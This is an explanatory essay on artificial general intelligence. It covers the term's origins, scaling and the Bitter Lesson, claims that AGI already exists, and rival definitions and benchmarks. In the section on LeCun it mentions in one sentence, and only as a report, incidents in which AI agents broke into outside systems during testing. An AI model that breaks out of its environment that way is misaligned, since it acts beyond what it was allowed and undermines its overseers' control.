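# Why some researchers decline to pursue artificial general intelligence, and the arguments that scale alone will not produce it

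## AGI as a goal and what scaling means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that can handle a wide range of tasks about as well as people can, though the exact meaning is disputed. Several of the largest AI companies name AGI as their goal. They have pursued it mostly by scaling, which means adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training data and computing power while leaving the method largely unchanged. Some researchers reject the goal, while others share it but think scaling will not be enough to reach it. Public debate tends to conflate these two objections, although a person can hold either one without the other.

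### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, which warned that future technologies might set off an arms race. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace a person in almost any industrial or military job. They did not have to be conscious, so long as they could do things like run a mine or plan a battle. Extrapolating from the growth of computer power, he thought machines would match brains, dollar for dollar, within a few decades.

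The phrase spread from a book rather than from Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a collection they were editing on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that he thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested the new phrase after Goertzel emailed friends for ideas. But Peter Voss, another researcher in the circle, told an interviewer for Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the name together. The obvious alternative, "strong AI", already had a meaning in philosophy and implied that everybody else's programs were weak. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, presented the term as a name for previously unnamed work that aimed to engineer general intelligence in the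 short term.

Building AGI was an unfashionable goal in the 1990s. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that people then took anyone who talked about building real thinking machines for "a nutcase". Some of the people who shared this goal later helped start companies to pursue it. Legg co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, with Demis Hassabis in 2010. A profile on the Society of Petroleum Engineers website describes Hassabis on stage that August, hesitating in mid-sentence before saying that he hoped to build "AGI". In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI used the term and promised to try to build AGI directly. By the time Bengio wrote *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, he could treat human-level AI as the declared goal of the leading companies.

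*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes an agreement between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft that denied Microsoft the benefit of any AGI, and leaked documents that set the threshold for AGI at $100 billion in profits. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). At the same briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" that was no longer a contractual trigger and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

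### What gets bigger

A neural network is a large web of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. If the inputs are 0.5 and 2 and the weights are 0.8 and −0.1, the sum is 0.4 − 0.2, or 0.2. Nearly all of a network's parameters are these weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions or more.

People compare a parameter to the connection between two neurons because both affect how strongly activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. The comparison is loose because a parameter is a single number that usually stays fixed after training, while a connection in the brain is a living structure that keeps changing. A network with as many parameters as the brain has connections would not necessarily be as capable as a brain.

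A training program sets these numbers automatically. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, a language model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word). The program then computes an error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The error is about 0.69 if the model gave that word a 50% chance, and about 2.30 if it gave it a 10% chance. The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of words.

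Some people expect general intelligence to come from predicting words because predicting them well takes more than grammar. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued to Musser that the task demands considerable knowledge of the world, and that a system that masters language can also do an open-ended range of other tasks. He thinks AGI arrived with the early language models.

Scaling became a strategy because a model's prediction error falls smoothly as parameters, data and computing power grow together. The curve is regular enough that engineers can train small models and forecast the error of a much larger one. Each further cut in error requires multiplying the resources, not just adding to them. Data must grow with model size, because a huge network trained on too little text wastes much of its size. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times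 the amount of text. The error curve does not directly predict which jobs a model will be able to do.

Still, a company can raise money on a forecastable return. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI was adopting a new legal structure mainly because it needed more capital to build AGI. OpenAI's largest training run so far, the one behind Astra, used more than 100,000 specialised chips known as GPUs.

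Brockman and Sutskever also quoted the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, the document that gave artificial intelligence its name, for the breadth of its ambition. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes another passage, which says that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small, but that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". The major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. The dispute over scale is in that sense as old as the field, and the companies have invested heavily in machine capacity, which the proposal described as the lesser obstacle.

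### After pre-training

Pre-training no longer uses all the computing power. In slides on the US Department of Energy's website, OpenAI (2023) described pre-training as "teaching the model intelligence" and placed reinforcement learning in a later stage, meant to fit the model to human values and preferences. That division is out of date, because reinforcement learning can also add ability. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts a model towards whatever earns reward. In 2023 the reward was mostly a person's approval. To add ability, the model can be rewarded for solving a mathematics problem correctly or writing a program that passes its tests. It makes many attempts, a checker marks them, and training makes the successful approaches more probable next time.

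A trained model also uses computing power when it answers, which is called inference compute or test-time compute. It can write out pages of reasoning before giving an answer, or make a hundred attempts and keep the best. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, presents inference compute as what makes massive swarms of agents possible. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal.

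The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model memory, tools and a way to act, but doesn't change its parameters. A model that fails at a programming task in a plain chat window may finish it in a harness that lets it run its code and read the error messages.

### Three readings of "scale alone"

The claim that "scale alone will not produce AGI" is ambiguous because "scale" can mean three things. In the narrowest sense, it means only more parameters. It can also mean more parameters, data and computing power in pre-training. In the broadest sense, it means more computing power at any stage, including during reinforcement learning and while the model is answering.

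An argument against scaling can refute the narrowest reading of the term without refuting the broadest. Suppose a ball sits under one of five cups, and a model must work out where it ends up from a written list of which pairs of cups change places. A standard language model passes each word through a fixed stack of layers, so it can take only a fixed number of sequential steps before the first word of its answer. That may be enough for ten swaps, but theorists have good reason to think, though they have not proved, that no fixed stack is enough for lists of every length. Widening the layers adds billions of parameters but no sequential steps, and adding more layers only raises the limit.

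If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, every new line depends only on the line before it and the next swap, and the model can write as many lines as the list requires. Using more inference compute in this way removes the obstacle. If scaling instead means pre-training on more text, it adds no steps to a direct answer, but it may well teach a model the habit of writing the steps down.

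The harness does not fit neatly into any of the three readings. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of scaling, says in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”* that most of the progress of the last couple of years came from something other than scaling. He calls the harness, with its loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, "really symbolic AI", the older tradition of explicit rules. If that classification is right, a system that depends on its harness is evidence against scale alone on any reading. A defender of scaling can answer that loops and interpreters have existed for decades, and that models have only recently become good enough to use them. Both descriptions fit the same system, so it would help to test how much of its performance remains when the harness is removed or given to a weaker model.

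### Four claims that people run together

Critics of AGI make several different claims. Some say that AGI is undefined, so nobody could tell whether a company had reached it. Some say that research would go better if it aimed at something else. Some say that nobody should build AGI, and some say that scale alone will not produce it. These claims call for different evidence. For example, a new record on a mathematics test bears on the claim about scale but has little bearing on the other three.

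Fletcher and Khan hold the first of these views, that AGI has no agreed definition. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that the vagueness helps people raise money, since a promise with no clear content and no date is nearly impossible to check. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes the bluntest case against the target, arguing that the field should pursue many specific scientific, engineering and societal goals instead. If researchers must have a single goal, it proposes "supporting and benefiting human beings". Marcus doubts that scale alone will produce AGI, but he hardly rejects the goal, since he has spent much of his career asking what a machine with human cognitive strengths would need.

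A researcher can hold more than one of these claims, as Yann LeCun does. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he started his own company, AMI Labs. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues both that AGI has no settled meaning and that it is a poor goal. It proposes aiming instead for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), measured by how fast a system learns new useful tasks. SAI is a more ambitious target than most versions of AGI, because such a system could learn to exceed people at anything important they do and could also take on tasks that people cannot do.

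*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun also considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models, which are internal models of how an environment behaves that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. His objection goes beyond doubting that scale is enough, because he thinks companies are scaling the wrong kind of system. But he sees no reason to stop developing AI. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, which he blames on leaky and badly designed test environments.

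Some people support the pursuit of AGI while accepting that the concept is imprecise. Goertzel grants that no real system will ever be totally general and that "intelligence" is poorly defined, but he ends the same essay with "Long live AGI!" Brockman calls the idea fuzzy and runs a company devoted to it. These positions are consistent because a goal can be worth pursuing before anyone can define it exactly, as medicine has long pursued health without a sharp definition of it.

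The people who want nobody to build AGI are often the ones who take its prospects most seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, state their thesis in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The same year, Hinton and Bengio signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI far beyond human level, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Doubts about scale make this position less urgent but do not refute it. If today's methods will stall, there is more time, but a better method could still arrive. The companies also acknowledge the danger. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists misuse, drastic accidents and societal disruption among the serious risks of AGI, but defends going ahead because the upside is so great.

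## The case for pursuing AGI and for reaching it by scale

### One system for many uses

Early successful AI systems each did one kind of task. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. SYSTRAN translated text, and IBM's Deep Blue played chess. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) points out that much of the hard engineering behind narrow AI goes into collecting and labelling data for a single task. Users of a general model can instead describe a new task in ordinary words, perhaps with a few examples, and the model attempts it even if its designers never had that task in mind.

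Leading AI companies promise large benefits from AGI. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and in *Planning for AGI and beyond* it describes a future in which everyone has help with almost any cognitive task, the world economy is richer and scientific discovery is faster. DeepMind's founders used to describe their plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", but his hopes are similar. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that such systems could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years.

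Science does not always need a general system. AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, and it earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The argument for a general system is that few scientific problems come with anything like the large public database of known protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. A system that could read the literature, write the code and plan the next experiment would be useful even where nobody has assembled the data.

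The goal of AGI also united scattered researchers. Musser writes that a small group kept pursuing it through the 1990s and never planned to stop at the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point".

### The Bitter Lesson

None of this requires scaling. The best-known argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

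Sutton's reasoning starts from the falling price of computation. Suppose the amount a dollar buys doubles every two years. It would be four times as much by the end of a four-year project, and about a thousand times as much after twenty years. But researchers tend to work as if the amount were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge almost the only way to improve a program. Adding it helps at first, and it is satisfying. Then progress levels off, partly because the hand-built knowledge complicates the program and makes extra computation harder to use. Eventually somebody overtakes them by using the new computation for search (trying out many possibilities and their consequences) or for learning. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers were fond of the approach that loses.

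He gives four cases. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to estimate who is winning. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers abandoned hand-designed detectors for edges and other features once neural networks could learn their own.

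Sutton also thinks researchers should stop trying to write down the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space, objects and other people, and build in only the methods for discovering them, because those contents are endlessly complex.

Sutton argues, from cases he chose, that one of two approaches tends to win. His argument does not show how much that approach can achieve, so it cannot show that scaling will produce AGI. It also does not recommend making any particular system bigger. Even the vision networks he praises kept a human idea, convolution, which applies the same small detector everywhere in an image. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided they improve with more computation.

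### The scaling hypothesis

In May 2020, a year after Sutton's essay, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. It had learned only to predict the next word, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen took this as evidence for an old and unpopular idea, which is a stronger claim than Sutton's. He argued that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks on varied data, and ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data at once. He compared this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

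He explained why predicting text should lead so far by following a model's error, measured in bits per character, as it learns. The error is one bit when the model gives the right character a 50% chance, and each further bit halves that chance. A model that has learned nothing has an error of 8 bits. Learning how often letters and spaces occur reduces the error to about 5 bits, and learning to spell reduces it to between 3 and 4. The model's sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits, and the error for people is about 0.7.

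Gwern thought the remaining gap, though numerically small, contained most of what we call intelligence. For example, if a model has to guess between "he" and "she" in a sentence about a woman named Janelle, the guess adds one bit to its loss. Over a sentence of about seventy characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Calling a character dead ten sentences after calling him alive adds even less on average. To avoid errors like these, a model has to keep track of causes, facts and what other people are thinking.

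A network might memorise examples instead of learning general rules, and at first this is easier. It can store thousands of worked sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition. But internet text contains far too many sums to store, and eventually the simplest model that predicts them all is one that does arithmetic. For Gwern, this is why size and variety matter together, because a small network, or one trained on narrow data, can rely on shortcuts.

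He had long found this argument unconvincing and "too much like a magic trick", since perfect prediction might well require understanding and still be out of reach. The task might need more text than exists, or the network might keep learning trivia indefinitely. GPT-3 changed his mind because the error kept falling as expected and a new ability appeared with it. Still, he admitted that nobody he knew of had predicted when that ability would appear, and that he could not say what the next fall in error would bring.

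Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, turn this admission into an objection. The claim that error falls along a regular curve as computation grows is testable, but they argue that the claim that new abilities will emerge is not, as long as nobody specifies which abilities or when. Some of the apparent jumps in ability may also result from how answers are scored. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time, and raising its accuracy per digit to 90% lifts that to 59%. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite work showing that such leaps become gradual progress when partial credit is given. If so, scaling is less mysterious than its proponents thought and probably easier to forecast.

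Belief in the scaling hypothesis mattered before the evidence was available. Gwern thought that in 2020 Google's laboratories had the hardware, money and people but lacked the vision, while OpenAI was betting the company on an idea that most researchers disdained. He quotes Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, saying that after data and computing power the missing ingredient was "conviction". This is probably the best evidence that a shared aim can organise research, though it comes from one company whose bet succeeded.

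Gwern also asked whether people would soon be discussing a model a hundred times larger, trained on video and images as well as text, at the core of an agent that learns and plans across thousands of tasks. An editor's note from October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes." But the forecast included reinforcement learning and planning, so it did not depend on pre-training alone.

His later view is more mixed. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern (2024, revised June 2026) writes that deep learning has begun to look like the final paradigm of AI, but he is troubled that its networks are "smart in such stupid ways". He proposes scaling differently, with far larger networks, small and carefully filtered datasets, and much bigger adjustments at each step of training. He hopes that such a network would do badly until late in training and then settle into a solution that generalises as people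 do, though he rates the idea "unlikely" to be right.

### Sutton against language models

Sutton calls language models a dead end, although many people cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to scale them. He told Sequoia Capital that the models are both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They turned an enormous amount of computation into ability, as he recommends, but they did so by absorbing what people had already written. He expects the finite supply of human knowledge to hold them back.

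Sutton set out his deeper complaint in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. It has no goal in the world, he said, so nothing in an ordinary conversation can establish that its response was wrong. Patel replied that imitation gives a model a good enough start to get some answers right, and that reinforcement learning can build on those. Such models had by then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions but has to learn the consequences of physical actions from the world. He agreed that nothing in principle prevents starting from human knowledge, but said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because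 researchers get locked into it.

Go programs first succeeded by learning from human games, then did better without them. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from records of human games, improved through self-play and beat a top professional in 2016. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and beat that version of AlphaGo by a hundred games to none. But Go has exact rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, and most tasks people want AI to do lack such rules.

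Sutton rejects simulating the rest of the world as an answer, calling reliance on synthetic data "a big mistake". His co-founder Khurram Javed argues that people have to decide which artificial data is good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. When their interviewer pointed out that several self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that teams of engineers have to build each simulator and keep correcting it. He has a fair point about the work involved, but it hardly shows that training in simulation fails.

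Sutton's alternative is an architecture he calls OaK, for "options and knowledge". The agent sets itself small problems, much as a baby does with a new toy. It learns a skill for solving each one, learns what each skill leads to, and uses that knowledge to plan. This depends on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after training ends and retains what it learns. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Sutton said that "we don't have it yet" and that this is why he cannot show OaK working at large scale, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). In July 2026 he left Keen, the company of the programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab. The lab aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI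 lab* (2026). Sutton still wants AGI and still believes in scale, but he rejects what the industry has chosen to scale.

### Scale plus a few inventions

Hassabis thinks researchers should scale up current systems as far as they can, because those systems will be at least a key component of AGI. But he thinks reaching it will probably also take one or two more breakthroughs.

His company has long shared this outlook. In 2020 Gwern wrote that DeepMind hoped to find the right algorithms for each part of a mammal's brain, such as those for long-term memory and exploration, and to scale each part once it worked. On this view no special ingredient separates people from rats, so a rat-level AGI would be most of the way to a human-level one. Sutton told Patel much the same about squirrels. But Sutton would start again, while Patel, like many in the industry, expects learning from experience to be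 built on top of language models.

The middle position is plausible, but almost any outcome would fit it. If a laboratory reaches AGI after any change to its methods, that change can count as the missing invention. The claim is testable only if somebody names the invention in advance and says what systems without it won't be able to do.

### The claim that AGI is already here

Some researchers think the question of how to reach AGI is out of date because AGI already exists. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the language models of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but it was general, and later computers only improved on it. They argued that the models were general in their topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input, and above all in their ability to follow instructions for tasks they had never seen.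 They granted that the models make mistakes, but said that fixing every mistake would amount to building superintelligence.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also separate two kinds of criticism. Some critics think a certain design will not work, and they would be proved wrong if a system with that design passed a good test. Others insist that a system must have a certain design to count as intelligent, whatever it can do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject that demand and say that people should improve any test that seems too easy. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, was unimpressed, and recalled that Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, had apparently once thought computer vision could be solved in a summer.

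Agüera y Arcas has since called language an "AGI-complete" task. The phrase adapts a term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a solution to it would yield solutions to all the others in the class. The human brain seems to be a counterexample, since, as Musser notes, people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly, and that they can call other programs where they are weak. This is a claim about how these models happen to work, and nobody has proved anything like completeness in the technical sense.

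Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to computer science, made the fullest case in *Nature* in 2026. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. This requires breadth and competence but, according to Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, not perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like design or superhuman ability. They sort the evidence into three levels of difficulty. The easiest is passing for human in conversation. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The hardest is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve.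 Chen and his colleagues hold that the best models have met the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on less evidence.

They answer many objections by asking whether we would hold the same thing against a person. Models state falsehoods confidently, but people have false memories too. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Models do not form their own goals, but neither did the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Models need far more text than a child hears, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who reached it in a year. This last answer is the weakest, because it works for a finished skill like chess, but if general intelligence includes picking up new skills, then the speed of learning is part of what we are measuring.

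*Nature* published several replies. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of the reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, objects that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, which benchmarks measure badly. Its best evidence is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often agreed on the final rating, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers anyway. That difference is more telling than the fact that both make mistakes. Other parts of the reply are less persuasive. It cites a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that figure depends on how fast firms adopt the technology as well as on what it can do. It also plays down AI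 proofs of isolated open problems in mathematics, but AI systems have since settled far more famous ones.

Knowing how a language model was trained does not show that it lacks intelligence, just as a complete account of how evolution built the brain would not show that people lack it. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that comparing models with people is unfair, because statistical prediction of text explains what models do without any appeal to intelligence, and we have no such alternative explanation for human thought. But engineers understand the training procedure much better than they understand what it produced. "We do not understand why we were successful", Bergen told Johnson.

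Philosophers raised a more basic problem in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin pointed out that a look-up table with a stored reply for every possible input could pass any test conducted through a keyboard without being intelligent. No such table would fit in the universe, but he says the example still shows that behaviour alone cannot define intelligence. He compared this to judging fruit in a shop, where a quick look is normally enough unless you know that people have been making convincing fakes. Tech Policy Press published a similar complaint, that the industry uses language to "forge the evidence" of thought. Maudlin's example does refute a definition based purely on behaviour, but it does not show that language models resemble the table. Gwern's point about arithmetic gives some reason to doubt that they do, since a model of limited size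 cannot store every answer.

Daniel Story objected to the definition itself. Chen and his colleagues define AGI by the cognitive tasks that people can do, some of which involve moving a body or handling objects. Yet they accuse critics who mention those tasks of human-centred bias. Story wrote that a disembodied alien might be intelligent but would not have AGI under this definition. Chen and his colleagues could fix this by counting only the work a person can do through a keyboard, but AGI would then mean something narrower than it did at the start of their article.

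## The objection that AGI has no precise definition

Any claim that AGI has arrived, or that it never will, depends on a definition of AGI, and the published definitions use different criteria. Some critics object only that there is no agreed definition, while others argue that no definition could succeed.

### The main definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition concerns only output, not consciousness or human-like thought. But "most" could mean most jobs, most tasks or most of what employers pay in wages. It is also unclear whether a program without a body could qualify, given how much paid work is physical. Fletcher and Khan describe a more precise version from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it without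 knowing that it is a machine. Mann would call AI "transformative" once it can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Even this threshold changes over time, because when software does a task almost for free, people stop paying much for it, and the work that still needs a person makes up a larger share of total pay.

For some years Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also depended on the definition of AGI. Willison (2026) traces changes in its wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under the $100 billion threshold, which The Information reported in December 2024, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to. Because this test measures profit, a search engine with no general ability could pass it, and a fully general system might fail if its makers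 gave it away. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

Six months later, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the AGI condition with dates. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would run through 2032 and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead. The companies chose to do without a workable definition of AGI, although they had more at stake in one than almost anyone. They may have had reasons other than the difficulty of defining it.

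Researchers have tried to be more exact. In 2007 Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure they called universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, which responds to every action with an observation and a reward. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could produce and in which the total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the average total reward that the agent earns in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

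Suppose there were only two environments, one needing 10 bits and the other 12. Their weights would be 1/1,024 and 1/4,096. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the more complex one would score about 0.0009, and an agent with the opposite results would score about 0.0003.

The measure doesn't depend on any resemblance to people, which Fletcher and Khan consider its appeal. But nobody can calculate it, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can find the shortest description of every one. The weights also depend on the programming language. Chess, for example, counts as simple in a language that has a built-in command for it. The formula gives a scale of intelligence but doesn't define where on that scale AGI begins.

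François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, objects to measuring intelligence by performance, because a system can perform well on a known task if developers train it on enough data. In 2019 he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. On this view, if two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, the one that needs ten rounds is far more intelligent than the one that needs ten million.

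The latest version of his test, ARC-AGI-3, drops a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, explains that it counts actions to measure how much experience a system needs, though this covers only experience during the test. GPT-6 Astra generally needed fewer actions than the human baseline, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than we are, would have read far less and would still learn better. Two people who agree that efficiency is what matters can therefore disagree about Astra, depending on whether they count its training.

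In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, separated how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. Their "Levels of AGI" grade general systems from "Emerging", roughly the standard of an unskilled person, through "Competent", at least the standard of the median skilled adult, up to "Superhuman". They thought the Competent level came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Using levels avoids a yes-or-no answer, but Fletcher and Khan object that it leaves open which tasks should count and how to sample them.

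*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It measures ten abilities with tests adapted from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account in psychology of how human mental abilities group together. The abilities, each worth 10% of the score, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

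Weighting the ten abilities equally is a convention. A system that was perfect at nine of them but remembered nothing from one day to the next would score 90% yet struggle to hold down most jobs. Using tests designed for people creates another problem. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so a psychologist can infer something about the others from a short test of one. That inference is much weaker for AI models, which have what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "jagged" profile.

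### One model under six definitions

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, shows how much these definitions differ. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk argued that the model was already a form of AGI.

| Definition | What it measures | Result for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not AGI, since it could not do most jobs on its own |
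| The $100 billion threshold | Ability to earn the early investors their maximum profits | Not AGI |
| Universal intelligence | Average reward across all computable environments | None, since nobody can calculate the score |
| Chollet's definition | Efficiency at learning new skills | Far below people on his puzzles |
| Levels of AGI | Performance across a wide range of tasks | "Emerging AGI", the lowest of five grades |
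| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human mental abilities | 27% |

These definitions differ in more than strictness. They can rank systems in opposite orders, so people using different definitions may disagree about which of two systems is closer to AGI. A model that has absorbed a library's worth of professional knowledge but learns slowly would rank above a quick learner that knows very little by the charter, and below it by Chollet's measure. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) makes this point about the definitions from DeepMind, Hendrycks and Chollet, and concludes that they are three different quantities rather than three estimates of one.

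Aguilera Briones also used each type of definition to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. DeepMind's levels, the psychological tests and Chollet's measure did not, and the economic definitions could not be applied without evidence of how much human labour AI had replaced. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts matter less than the differences between them.

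### Whether any definition could succeed

Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors tabulate definitions of AGI that they consider failures. Majumdar (2026) goes further in *The Relativity of AGI* and tries to prove that the term has no meaning until somebody specifies the tasks.

He treats AGI as a relation between an agent and four things: a family of possible tasks, a probability distribution that sets how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. An agent is AGI relative to those four if it meets nine conditions. It must score well on most tasks, learn new ones within the budget, benefit from earlier practice, combine its skills, and cope with small changes to a task. It must also pursue goals, gain from using tools, judge its own chances of success accurately, and respect constraints.

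His central result is that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. To prove it, he takes an agent that does well at one task and badly at another. The agent passes an exam made up only of the first task and fails an exam made up only of the second. This result is hardly surprising. It shows that "this system is AGI" is an incomplete statement unless the tasks are specified, but it doesn't show that every choice of tasks is equally good. The tasks that people now do for a living, weighted by the hours they spend on them, would be a sensible choice, and it would matter a great deal if a machine could do them. Legg and Hutter's weights are another choice, although they depend on the programming language used.

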